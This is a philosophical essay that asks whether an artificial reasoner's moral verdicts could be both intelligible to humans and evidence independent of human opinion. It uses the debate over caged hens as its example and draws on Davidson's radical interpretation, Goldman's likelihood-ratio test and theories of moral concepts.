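# Can an artificial reasoner's moral verdicts be both independent of humans and intelligible to them?

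## The dilemma, step by step

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people can know, or have good reason to believe, that a moral claim is true. Until recently, it had to consider only human judges. Artificial intelligence (AI) could be another kind of judge, which raises the question of whether humans could learn anything about morality from it that they had not taught it first.

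An artificial reasoner's moral verdict is intelligible if humans understand it as an answer to the moral question they asked, and independent if it carries information beyond what human opinion already supplies. A fairly simple argument suggests that no verdict can be both. A reasoner without human concepts cannot answer a human moral question. If it does have those concepts, it seems to have adopted human morality along with them, so its agreement with humans appears only to repeat what they already think.

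### Why anyone wants an independent witness

Twenty witnesses who tell the same story in court seem much less likely to be mistaken than one. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that this intuition assumes the witnesses are independent enough. If most of them blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

Human moral opinion may suffer from a version of this problem. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, reviews the usual explanations of where human ethics came from. Natural selection favoured emotions such as empathy, and culture shaped those dispositions further. If these causes would have produced much the same moral opinions whether or not the opinions were true, then the agreement of several billion people is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their opinions independently. Polling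 more people would not help, since they would share the same ancestry, but consulting a mind with a different origin might.

The hope is strongest among those who accept moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a scenario in which moral values are objective, so an AI could discover them regardless of the details of human nature or its own, and would adopt them whether or not its designers wanted that. Lu argues more cautiously that the ethics of present systems merely reflects the people who build them, but that if universal moral truths exist, a future AI able to test its own moral judgments against reasons and counterexamples might converge with humans on some judgments. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) raises the worry that, because training data are products of human culture, an AI that finds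 a coherent moral pattern may have found only a pattern in what humans have written.

### Three reasoners and a cage

The debate over caging farm animals illustrates the argument. Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026) reports that the European Union could ban the practice after a court ruling. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority recommend avoiding cages, according to the agency's *Alternatives to cages recommended to improve broiler and hen welfare*. Much is also known about the facts. *Welfare of laying hens on farm*, a scientific opinion on the main European husbandry systems, ranks harms by severity, duration and frequency, and lists bone lesions, trouble resting and the inability to forage among the most relevant.

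Now put a moral question to three imaginary reasoners: is it cruel to keep hens in small cages?

The Surveyor knows every fact about the bones, sleep and behaviour of hens but has no evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, cruel or required. It can reply with fracture rates. The Pupil has read a vast amount of human text and learned how people use the word "cruel". It replies that the practice is cruel. The Deriver has all the Surveyor's facts and one evaluative concept, "ought". It might reply that people ought not to keep hens this way, which is close to what the humans asked but is not yet an answer about cruelty.

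The dilemma runs as follows.

1. A verdict is evidence on a human moral question only if it answers that question.
2. Answering the question requires the concepts in which humans ask it.
3. Having those concepts brings human moral content with it, that is, substantive moral commitments such as that causing pain for fun is wrong.
4. Verdicts that rest on inherited moral content are not independent evidence.

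Therefore no verdict is both intelligible to humans and independent of them.

Premises 1 and 2 rule out the Surveyor, and premises 3 and 4 rule out the Pupil. The Deriver is an attempt at a middle position. It shares with humans a concept so general that the concept may contain very little human morality, and it works out the specific judgments alone.

Premise 1 concerns verdicts, meaning judgments that someone could set beside a human judgment as a second opinion. The Surveyor's fracture rates are evidence about the cages, just as an X-ray is evidence in an assault trial, but the people who read that evidence still have to make the moral judgment themselves.

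The argument also has a small gap between premises 3 and 4. A reasoner might inherit some moral content with the concept "cruel" but make little use of that content in reaching its verdict on hens. The conclusion follows only if the inherited content produces the verdict.

### Concepts, words and beliefs

A concept is what a thinker must grasp in order to ask or answer a given question. It differs from the word for it, since English speakers say "cruel" and German speakers say *grausam* for the same concept. It also differs from the beliefs that people hold with it. A poultry farmer and an animal-rights campaigner can disagree completely about whether cages are cruel, but they must share the concept of cruelty to be disagreeing about the same thing. So the concept alone cannot include the verdict on cages, and anyone who defends premise 3 has to say which moral content it does include. Philosophers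 disagree about how much that is.

The answer may depend on the kind of concept. Thin concepts, such as good, right and ought, evaluate with little descriptive content. Thick concepts, such as cruel, brave and honest, both describe and evaluate. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "selfish". To call an act selfish is to find it bad in some way, but not every bad act is selfish, since the agent must also have given herself a certain priority over others. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick", described such concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Thin concepts were supposed to guide action only. Moral realists can object that whether "good" applies also depends on the world, because it depends on objective values, and the exact boundary between thick and thin concepts remains in dispute.

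The extension of a concept is the set of things it is true of. The extension of "cruel" contains every cruel act, including acts that nobody has ever recognised as cruel. These unrecognised acts matter to the dilemma because an independent witness would be most useful where human usage differs from the extension. They also raise a difficulty for the Surveyor, because some philosophers deny that anyone taught the extension of "cruel" as a long list of physical descriptions could continue the list correctly without understanding the evaluative outlook behind it.

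A concept's normative role is the part it plays in settling what to do. Lau's example is "ought". People who judge that they ought to do something are typically motivated to do it, approve of others who do it, and blame themselves and others for failing to do it. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, distinguishes this role from the property the concept ascribes, and gives reasons to doubt that the role determines the property. If it does not, the Deriver could have a concept that guides its conduct exactly as "ought" guides human conduct but is true of different actions. Humans would hear a familiar word and might mistake the verdict for an answer to their own question.

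### Evidential independence

"Independent" needs a definition too. Write C for the claim that keeping hens in small cages is cruel, H for what an inquirer already knows about human opinion on the matter, and V for a reasoner's verdict that the practice is cruel. The verdict is evidentially independent of human opinion if this likelihood ratio differs from 1:

P(V | C, H) / P(V | not-C, H)

The numerator is the probability that the reasoner's verdict is "cruel" if the practice is cruel, and the denominator is the probability of the same verdict if the practice is not cruel. Both probabilities assume that human opinion is already known. By Bayes' theorem, an inquirer who learns the verdict should multiply the odds on C by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

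Suppose, using invented numbers, that human opinion leaves the inquirer 70% confident that the cages are cruel (odds of 7 to 3). The Pupil says "cruel" with 95% probability whenever most humans do, whether or not they are right. Its ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the inquirer stays at 70%. Suppose another reasoner, given the same human opinion, would say "cruel" with 80% probability if the cages are cruel and 40% if they are not. If it says "cruel", its ratio is 2, so the odds become 14 to 3 and the inquirer's confidence rises to about 82%. If it had said "not cruel", the ratio would have been 0.2/0.6 and confidence would have fallen to about 44%.

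The test comes from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which applies it to a layperson wondering whether a second expert's agreement adds anything to the first expert's opinion. Goldman's clearest case is a guru with slavish followers. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a follower's agreement is certain whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. Someone who follows the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing, as long as the rate is the same when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and the Pupil, with the numbers above, is a non-discriminating reflector of human opinion.

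A language model does not show independence just by departing from human moral opinion now and then. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each exam question. On a six he writes the opposite of what his reliable neighbour Beth wrote, and otherwise he copies her. Chad is right more often than not and sometimes departs from Beth, but his answers are no use to anyone who has seen hers. High agreement is equally poor evidence of copying. Barnett notes that two people who each answer correctly five times in six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right.

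The definition presupposes that humanity as a whole can be wrong. In their model of opinion, Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude any notion of correctness on which people's actual opinions determine what is correct, and the same exclusion applies here. If "cruel" meant whatever most humans call cruel, human opinion would settle C and no further verdict could add to it. The facts about hens are the same in the top line and the bottom line, so the probability "if the practice is not cruel" is what an unsure inquirer should expect on the supposition that the moral answer is no, not what would happen on a different farm.

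### Causal independence is something else

Two opinions are causally independent when neither influenced the other. Causal independence can occur without evidential independence, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two.

People who never communicate can still form opinions that share a cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors whom sunny weather makes lenient, and who can therefore make the same errors without speaking to each other. Barnett gives a more extreme example, in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. Each of them may have discovered the method alone, but if nobody misapplies it, they will all give the same answer about any given bird. Their combined verdict therefore deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's verdict.

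Researchers have measured correlated errors in language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. From the correlation between their errors on the main dataset, Kohli calculated that the nine models carried as much information as 2.18 fully independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a stronger effect when they asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two responses. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. The experiment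 did not identify the cause of the correlation.

These studies show that models built by separate companies can fail to provide independent evidence. They show less about whether models are independent of humans. Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so a model that was right when the majority was wrong would have been counted as wrong.

The reverse case, in which an opinion derives from another but still adds evidence, matters more for the dilemma. Goldman describes a second expert who hears the first expert's reasons, thinks of objections the first never considered, and finds that they fail. In Barnett's version, Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it, with a 50% chance of catching any mistake. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six and that Chad never changes a correct answer. He is certain to agree when she is right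 and has a 50% chance of agreeing when she is wrong. His agreement is therefore twice as likely if she is right, so it raises confidence in her answer from 83% to 91%, even though he took the answer from her.

Premise 4 is therefore weaker than it looks. "Inherited" describes only where an opinion came from, and Chad's checked answer shows that an inherited opinion can still have a likelihood ratio above 1, which is what "independent evidence" requires. A defender of the premise must add that nothing the Pupil does with human moral content makes it likelier to say "cruel" when humans are right than when they are wrong. That is plausible for a system that only repeats what it has read, but less so for one that notices, say, that people who accept a cage for a hen would condemn it for a dog, and asks what the difference is.

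### Which evidence bears on which premise

Two claims here concern understanding, namely that a verdict must answer the human question and that answering it takes human concepts. Most of the evidence on them is philosophical argument, particularly about radical interpretation, which is working out what a wholly unknown speaker means and believes from behaviour and circumstances alone. AI systems that form concepts nobody taught them allow a more practical test, since researchers can try to translate those concepts and see how far they get.

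The claim that human concepts bring human moral content draws on the widest range of work. Thought experiments describe communities that use a word the way English speakers use "good" or "ought" but apply it to different things. If such a community disagrees with English speakers about what is good, rather than talking about something else, then the concept itself cannot contain much about which things are good. Surveys can test whether non-philosophers see the cases that way, and comparisons across languages can show which moral concepts humans share. Experiments on language models bear on a related question, whether a system that learns moral words from human text also absorbs the moral opinions in that text. A model might absorb them even if the concepts did not require it, and in that case the Pupil would still be an echo.

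Those experiments also bear on premise 4, as do formal derivations. If "ought" and the facts about hens were enough to yield a specific judgment about cages, that judgment would depend on very little that the Deriver had inherited. None of this gives us the likelihood ratio for a moral witness. Goldman observes that a layperson can check an astronomer's eclipse forecast by going outside on the day, but people checking a verdict about cruelty have to rely mainly on their own moral judgments.

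## Why a reasoner without human concepts could not answer human moral questions

The Surveyor cannot say whether the cages are cruel, because it has no evaluative concepts. Another artificial reasoner, the Stranger, might have evaluative concepts, but none that match human ones. When someone shows it a film of hens in small cages, it prints "glim". The word seems to matter to it, since it goes out of its way to prevent some of the things it labels glim. Has it told us whether the cages are cruel?

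Nobody can tell without knowing what "glim" means. In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) considered how an interpreter could work out the meaning of such a word without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker. He concluded that the interpreter can succeed only if the interpreter and the speaker already agree about a great deal, including what is worth wanting.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

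Radical interpretation is hard because what a speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Suppose a speaker utters the same sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean that it is raining, which the speaker believes, or it may mean that the sun is shining, which the speaker wrongly believes every time.

Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that the interpreter must first find out which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances. In "Expressing Evaluations", a 1984 lecture, Davidson added desire as a third unknown, alongside belief and meaning, and started with desire instead. The interpreter then knows only which of two sentences the speaker would rather have be true, and understands neither.

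Logic comes first. Davidson borrowed a version of decision theory from Richard Jeffrey. In it, the desirability (des) of a tautology, such as "it will snow or it won't", is an average of the desirability of any sentence S and that of its negation, weighted by how probable the speaker thinks each of them is:

des(tautology) = P(S) × des(S) + P(not-S) × des(not-S)

It follows that nobody can consistently prefer both S and not-S to a tautology. If winning the lottery would be better than no news, then not winning must be at least slightly worse. The interpreter looks for an expression that joins sentences in either order and fits this pattern throughout. Davidson argued that such an expression can only mean "not both". "Not both S and S" is the negation of S, and logicians can define "and", "or" and "if" from "not both" alone.

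The same equation yields the speaker's degrees of belief, once further comparisons have put the speaker's desires on a scale. If a tautology scores zero, the speaker's odds on S are −des(not-S)/des(S). In Davidson's example, a speaker wants "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" to be true as much as "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Suppose, using invented numbers, that each scores 1. If nuclear war scores −9,999, the speaker must put the odds against it at 9,999 to 1. If not finding a quarter scores −0.001, the odds against finding one must be 1,000 to 1. The interpreter can calculate all this before knowing that the sentences are about wars and coins.

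The interpreter can only then begin to work out what the words refer to. The interpreter notices that the speaker gives one sentence a high probability when it is raining nearby, and a lower one when the rain is hard to see, and guesses that it means "it is raining". If accepting another sentence makes the speaker more confident that it is raining, that sentence might mean that there is a patter on the roof. The interpreter works up to more abstract sentences by tracking what the speaker treats as evidence for what. Davidson wanted to know what must be true of a speaker for this method to work. He did not think that anyone really learns a language this way.

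### What the interpreter has to assume

The search for "not both" works only if the speaker's preferences are mostly consistent by the interpreter's own logic. The guess about rain works only if the speaker notices much the same surroundings as the interpreter and is usually right about them. Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* describes these requirements as principles of coherence and correspondence. Davidson called them together the principle of charity. The name is a little misleading because the interpreter has to be charitable in this sense. An interpreter who will not assume that the speaker is usually right has no reason to prefer "it is raining" to "the sun is shining" as a translation.

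This limits how much disagreement an interpreter can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* uses trees as an example. Suppose we translate a foreign word as "tree" and then discover that its users repeatedly disagree with us about trees. At some point it becomes more likely that we have mistranslated the word and that their beliefs are true beliefs about something else.

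Davidson thought the same holds for values. "The Objectivity of Values" (1995) argues that people learn what others mean by "good", "that was wrong" or "how brave" just as they learn what others mean by "rain", by seeing what speakers apply the words to. If someone applies "brave" to conduct wildly different from what an interpreter would call brave, the interpreter can always decide that the speaker's word does not mean brave. David Cooper had already extended the argument to moral concepts in "Moral Relativism" (1978), one of several works the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites for this step. On this view, an interpreter can identify someone's belief as moral only if the two share a background of moral beliefs.

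We can translate "glim" as "cruel", and so treat the Stranger's response to the hens as an answer to the human question, only if the Stranger agrees with us about other cases. If it also prints "glim" when it sees a man beating a dog, a child pulling the wings off a fly and a guard starving a prisoner, but not when it sees a vet setting a bone, the translation looks good. If it instead prints "glim" for the hens, for brick walls and for most sonnets, its output about the hens is the same, but nobody would take it as a verdict on cruelty.

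That agreement has little value as evidence. An interpreter who relied on those cases to translate "glim" would have rejected any translation on which the Stranger approved of starving prisoners. The interpreter was bound to find agreement whether or not humans are right about prisoners, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Davidson made a similar point about logic, calling shared norms of rationality "an inescapable artifact of interpretation", and he denied that whatever people agree on must be true. The case of the hens is different because the interpreter did not need it to settle the translation. The Stranger could have judged that case either way and still have meant "cruel" by "glim".

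### How much agreement interpretation needs

The argument from trees may not apply as easily to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that moral concepts may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". When two groups laugh at completely different things, we don't suspect a mistranslation, because we expect people to differ in what amuses them. Davidson held that his argument also covers evaluations, but even if he was right, it may cover only very basic ones.

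Lillehammer develops this reply while accepting Davidson's theory of the mind for the sake of argument. The values that an interpreter must find in every speaker are mostly formal, such as avoiding contradiction and pursuing one's desires in light of one's beliefs. Davidson conceded that conceptions of fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role in interpretation. Communists, liberals and the Taliban can understand one another well enough to say that each believes in justice, and Lillehammer sees nothing in Davidson's argument to settle their dispute.

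This reply seems right about what it takes to interpret someone as an agent. The Stranger could share human logic, pursue its goals sensibly and have no objection to anything humans call cruel. An interpreter could then work out what it wanted and what it believed about hens, but would have no grounds for translating any of its words as "cruel", because formal values do not distinguish cruelty from kindness. So thin agreement is enough to understand the Stranger as an agent, but not to understand it as answering a question about cruelty, which also requires some agreement about cruelty.

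### Contents that nobody can translate

Davidson wrote that anyone we could not interpret by our own beliefs and values would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". If he was right, a reasoner could not have moral concepts that humans cannot translate, because our failure to translate its outputs would show that they meant nothing.

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, reject this inference. They imagine a community where average lifespans are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and finds the crucial factor. It identifies this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease, but it might also be a cause that corresponds to no human category. In the second case, the system would be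 classifying things, perhaps very successfully, with a predicate that no human expression matches.

They reply to Davidson in two ways. First, an interpreter might recognise that an activity is intelligent and guided by beliefs and desires, yet find that no human category sorts things the same way. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation might not get started, because it needs a speaker with beliefs, desires or rational actions, and an AI system might have only distant analogues of these. That failure could show a limit of the method rather than an absence of meaning.

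Cappelen and Dever have to explain how such a system differs from a pet rock. In their example, Alex insists that a rock is saying that it is snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. To rule this out, Cappelen and Dever turn to metasemantics, the theory of what makes a word or thought mean what it does, and then ask why only some facts can determine meaning. On one theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. This suits names, because people use them to pass on information about distant things that they know imperfectly. The position of quartz crystals serves no comparable purpose for a rock. But an AI system that helps steer an economy might have states whose contents help explain how well or badly it does so,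 even if those contents are probability distributions over strategies in games that no human plays.

This is a plausible reply to Davidson's claim about thought, but it does not help the Stranger answer a human question. Cappelen and Dever themselves make this point about more ordinary systems. Doctors who ask a diagnostic system whether a tumour is malignant want its output to answer that question, so the output must have human content. The person asking about the hens is in the same position.

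Printing English would not be enough for the Stranger to answer human moral questions either. Cappelen and Dever warn that a system which outputs "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk, since it could be using human words with meanings of its own. Davidson similarly argued in "Turing's Test" (1990) that fluent replies show that a computer has mastered the syntax of a language, but that an interpreter who wants to know what it means has to see which things in a shared world cause its responses.

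### Matching the nearest human concept

If no human concept matches "glim" exactly, people could settle for the nearest one. Cappelen and Dever call this strategy bridging, and something like it may already be common. The logician Gottlob Frege doubted that two speakers ever attach the same sense to a proper name, but thought they could communicate if the senses were similar. One content can also be part of another, as when a verbal description captures some of what a painting represents. Contents of different kinds can correspond too. "Ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it, but a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will understand it well enough. Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication*" because it resembles communication but does not require both sides to have the same content.

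However, similarity is a poor basis for a moral verdict. Suppose an interpreter tries "glim" on 100 cases where humans agree about cruelty, and it matches "cruel" in 97 of them. This does not mean that the Stranger's verdict on caged hens has a 97% chance of matching the truth about cruelty. All three mismatches might involve animals that have never known better conditions, and most caged hens never have. The interpreter also cannot check the match on hens directly, because humans disagree about whether caging them is cruel.

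A concept that overlaps with cruelty is more useful, but only one of its two possible verdicts answers our question. If everything glim is cruel and has some further feature, we can infer from "glim" that the cages are cruel, but nothing from "not glim". If "glim" instead means only one necessary part of cruelty, such as causing suffering, we can infer from "not glim" that the cages are not cruel, but "glim" leaves the question open. In both cases, someone has to establish how the two concepts are related, and the Stranger cannot do so without having the concept of cruelty.

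Cappelen and Dever also suggest matching concepts by function. Their example is a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids an AI system to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A system without the concept of harm could not follow that law as written, but its designers could look for one of the system's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing and build the rule on that. This might be enough for a safety rule, since designers can choose a concept that forbids too much. An overly broad concept would not do for a moral verdict, because calling harmless things cruel is as much an error as missing cruel ones. Two concepts can also have the same function while being true of different things, as the imagined communities with a foreign "ought" illustrate.

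### Learning the foreign concept

Humans could instead learn the Stranger's concept and use it themselves, which Cappelen and Dever call integration. Some machine-learning researchers have tried to learn concepts that AI systems formed in training. Whether this works depends on how the word for the new concept gets its meaning. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring to the system.

In semantic deference, the deference is part of what the word means. English speakers could easily stipulate that "glim" means "has whatever feature the Stranger picks out when it prints 'glim'", but they would learn almost nothing by doing so. Cappelen and Dever compare it to defining "iliadic" as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek. People who know no Greek can use that word without knowing what the opening says. Similarly, a farmer could correctly report that the cages are glim without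 knowing whether that was a reason to open them.

In metasemantic deference, people's reliance on the Stranger determines what the word means without being part of its meaning. People already defer to human experts in this way. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still mean elm by "elm" because botanists can tell them apart, and the word refers to a kind of tree, not to botanists' opinions. If people could defer to the Stranger in the same way, "glim" would become a real concept of theirs, which they could apply to new cases and argue over.

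It is unclear whether humans could acquire the reasoner's concepts by deferring to it. Cappelen and Dever note that deferring to someone partly involves thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not have knowledge in that sense. The reasoner's words might also get their meaning in a way that excludes humans. If the meaning comes from causal contact with other users, people could acquire the concepts by dealing with the system for a while. If it comes from conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may be unable to acquire them, because the system may be unable to take part in such conventions with humans.

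But suppose that integration succeeds and people fully understand the verdict that the cages are glim. They had asked whether the cages were cruel. Someone who accepts the verdict can still ask whether glim things are cruel, or whether anyone ought to prevent them. Answering either question requires a further claim, such as that people ought to prevent whatever is glim. The Stranger cannot supply that claim because it has no concept of "ought".

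After using the new concept for a while, people might decide that "glim" had been the better thing to ask about. Cappelen and Dever mention that the concept of mass in relativity theory may not be fully expressible in the language of earlier physics, and physicists are better off for having changed concepts. A foreign concept could similarly help humans in ethics, but it would do so by giving them a new question, and they would have to use their own judgment to decide that it was more worth asking than the old one.

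### An ethics of the machine's own

Lu takes the possibility of a foreign ethics seriously and proposes that an AI system has its own ethics, rather than one its designers imposed, if it has three capacities. Moral reasoning requires it to derive the principles it should follow, not just apply principles it was given. Moral intentionality requires it to intend to do what is right based on those principles, so a driverless car that avoids pedestrians because of its programming does not qualify. Moral reflection requires it to examine its own principles and revise them when they conflict. A military drone that learns to spare medics because it loses points for hitting them has not examined or revised its principles in this way.

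The test concerns what a system can do and leaves open whether it is conscious. Lu compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. Observers attributed Deep Blue's chess victories to brute-force search and human-supplied rules. When AlphaGo began to win at Go with moves that professionals then studied and adopted, it became natural to credit the program with insight into the game. Lu thinks that a system whose moral judgments were similarly novel and instructive would deserve similar credit. Lu denies that current language models qualify, because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). That reason is hard to reconcile with the test, because if only capacities matter, the way a model generates its sentences cannot show that it is unable to derive principles.

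Lu also argues that the standard theories of moral language may not fit such a system. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express emotions, desires or similar attitudes, and are neither true nor false. But a machine could meet all three conditions without having emotions or desires. Cognitivists hold that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false, but the machine might not have beliefs in the human sense either. One could try to avoid the problem by using only the type of sentence to classify the machine's "genocide is wrong" as a command or an assertion. Lu replies that both camps use mental states to explain what makes something a command or an assertion, so the problem remains.

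This is a gap in the theories, though perhaps not a deep one. Cappelen and Dever describe how a theory of meaning might replace human perception with data input and human action with data output. Theorists of moral language could try something similar. For example, they could define an attitude as any state that steers a system's choices the way disapproval steers human choices.

A harder problem for Lu is that all three conditions contain the word "moral". To apply them, an observer has to recognise a system's reasoning as moral and not as, say, an elaborate concern for symmetry. If Davidson and Cooper are right, the observer can do that only by finding enough familiar moral judgments in it. Lu suggests that a superintelligent system's ethics might become incomprehensible to humans, and that this would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. But an observer who found nothing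 familiar in the system's principles would have no reason to call them an ethics.

Lu's suggestion makes more sense if only the reasoning is incomprehensible. A system that shared the human concept of cruelty, and agreed with humans about the dog and the prisoner, might reach its verdict on hens by comparing millions of cases in a way no person could follow. People would then understand its claim that the cages are not cruel, but not why it reached that conclusion.

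## How much moral content comes with a shared concept

A reasoner that lacks the concept of cruelty cannot tell anyone whether caging hens is cruel. The next step of the dilemma is the claim that a reasoner with the concept must also have taken on human moral commitments. Whether that is true depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers have given at least five answers for moral concepts. The least demanding requires only a rule that connects judgments to intentions, while the most demanding makes most of ordinary morality part of the meaning of moral words.

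### A rule for deciding what to do

Ralph Wedgwood defends the least demanding answer. In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, he argues that the role a moral term plays in thought is enough to give it its meaning and determine what it refers to. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, explains how this works for "better". Suppose a farmer accepts that calling the vet is, all things considered, a better thing for her to do now than going to bed. According to Wedgwood's rule, if it is rational for her to accept this, it is also rational for her to intend to call the vet rather than go to bed, if she does either. Anyone disposed to follow this rule without needing further justification for it has the concept.

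The rule excludes only a mismatch between judgment and intention, so a reasoner could follow it and judge anything better than anything else. It could judge that caging hens is better than freeing them, or that torturing a prisoner is better than leaving him alone. If Wedgwood is right, premise 3 of the dilemma, that human concepts bring human moral content with them, is false of "better" and also of the Deriver's one evaluative concept, "ought", which Wedgwood later explained in a similar way.

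Such a thin rule may not be enough to make the concept true of anything in particular. Wedgwood answers that "better" refers to whichever relation makes the rule correct. This relation holds between two actions, an agent and a time exactly when it is correct for the agent to prefer the first action to the second. Schroeter and Schroeter object in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?* (2003) that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". A person could toss a coin to decide which of two acts to call better, and then always intend that act. She would follow the rule perfectly, but nothing in her use of the word would suggest that it refers to a feature of the acts.

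Sinclair develops the objection into a dilemma for Wedgwood. If the rule alone determines what "better" stands for, we have no more reason to think it stands for a real property than to think "not" does. If something besides the rule helps determine it, two people could follow the same rule but have concepts that apply to different things. Sinclair concludes that the theory fits best with non-cognitivism, on which moral judgments are closer to desires than to beliefs. This is a problem for the Deriver. Its "ought" contains almost no human morality, but for the same reason it is hard to say what would make its verdicts correct.

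Some philosophers also doubt that the practical role is part of the meaning. In *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, Vayrynen (2022) observes that moral philosophers usually assume it is, at least for words such as "good", "right" and "ought", but rarely defend the assumption.

### Contact with the property itself

Richard Boyd ties moral words more firmly to the world by treating "wrong" much like "water". People used "water" to talk about H2O long before anyone knew about hydrogen, because H2O was what led them to use the word. On Boyd's view, "wrong" similarly stands for whatever property causally regulates people's use of it.

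A reasoner doesn't have to accept any particular moral verdict to share our concept of wrongness. People who thought water was an element still meant water by "water", and a reasoner could mean wrong by "wrong" while making moral mistakes about hens, promises or punishment. But it could not be mistaken about nearly everything, because wrongness would then no longer regulate its use of the word.

Humans could be mistaken too. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) resists classing moral terms with "water", but agrees that they behave similarly in some ways. One similarity is that people have to discover whether a proposed definition of a moral term is correct, and cannot settle it by looking at current usage. If so, everyone now alive could have the wrong idea of what makes an act cruel.

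On a causal theory, it matters how the reasoner came into contact with cruelty. The Pupil's only contact was reading what people wrote when cruel acts led them to use the word "cruel". That may be enough for the Pupil's word to mean cruel, but it also passes on whatever mistakes those people made. Another reasoner might learn the word in the same way and then study hens for itself, so that their suffering affected its verdicts directly. Both would have the concept, but the second could notice cruelty that human writers had missed.

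### Deferring to other speakers

People who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still mean elms when they say "elm", because they defer to botanists. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people can even have a concept they partly misunderstand. In his best-known example, a patient tells a doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, but the patient is still talking about arthritis, and he accepts the doctor's correction.

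Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on the same philosophical tradition to argue that a language model's words can refer to things, even though the model does not interact with the world as human speakers do. On a view like this, the Pupil could mean by "cruel" what people mean by it, because it got the word from them.

A reasoner that has a concept by deferring to others about its meaning needs no particular moral belief, but it must be willing to accept correction. For "arthritis", we know that doctors can correct us. No group has the same authority over "cruelty", and deferring to the majority would have absurd results. If the majority decided what "wrong" means, the first people to call slavery wrong in a society that approved of it would have been misusing the word.

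An artificial reasoner therefore has to defer to humans about what "cruel" means without deferring to every human verdict about what is cruel. This is difficult because the two can be hard to separate. When a parent tells a child "no, that isn't cruel", the parent may be correcting the child's English or the child's ethics, and the child may be unable to tell which. A language model may be unable to tell either, although it would take experiments to find out how much opinion models absorb along with moral words.

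### Moral fixed points

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that a few moral beliefs do come with the concept. On their theory, some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, which are true because of the nature of the concepts in them. One of these "moral fixed points" is that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure. Another is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice.

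The claims are weaker than they first appear. They apply only to beings like us in a world like ours, and "wrong" is short for "pro tanto wrong", which means that something counts against the act but weightier considerations could override it. Even so, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that a system of rules must include a wide enough range of the fixed points to count as a morality.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that conceptual truths need not be as trivial as the usual examples, such as that all red things are red. Some are hard to see. For example, it is plausibly a truth about the concept of knowledge that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, yet philosophers did not generally recognise this until 1963. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest several signs of a conceptual truth. It is necessarily true if it is true at all, people can know it by reflection alone, and it helps to define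 its subject, so that denying it baffles people who understand the words.

A reasoner could accept every fixed point on their list and still approve of the cages. The list includes the claim that the interests of others sometimes outweigh our own, but not whether hens are among those others. Adding a fixed point against making hens suffer would not settle the matter either, because it would be pro tanto, and the reasoner would still have to weigh the suffering against the price of eggs.

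It is also unclear whether having the concept forces anyone to accept the fixed points. Error theorists, who hold that moral claims are systematically untrue, reject all of them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that such people have a conceptual deficiency, but Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, argue that they do not. The answer depends largely on how broadly one uses the term. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau apply it both to people who lack the concept of wrongness and to people who have it but reject its plain implications because a philosophical argument has persuaded them. A reasoner of the second kind could deny that it is wrong to humiliate people for fun. Having the concept would then make the usual verdict very likely, but not certain.

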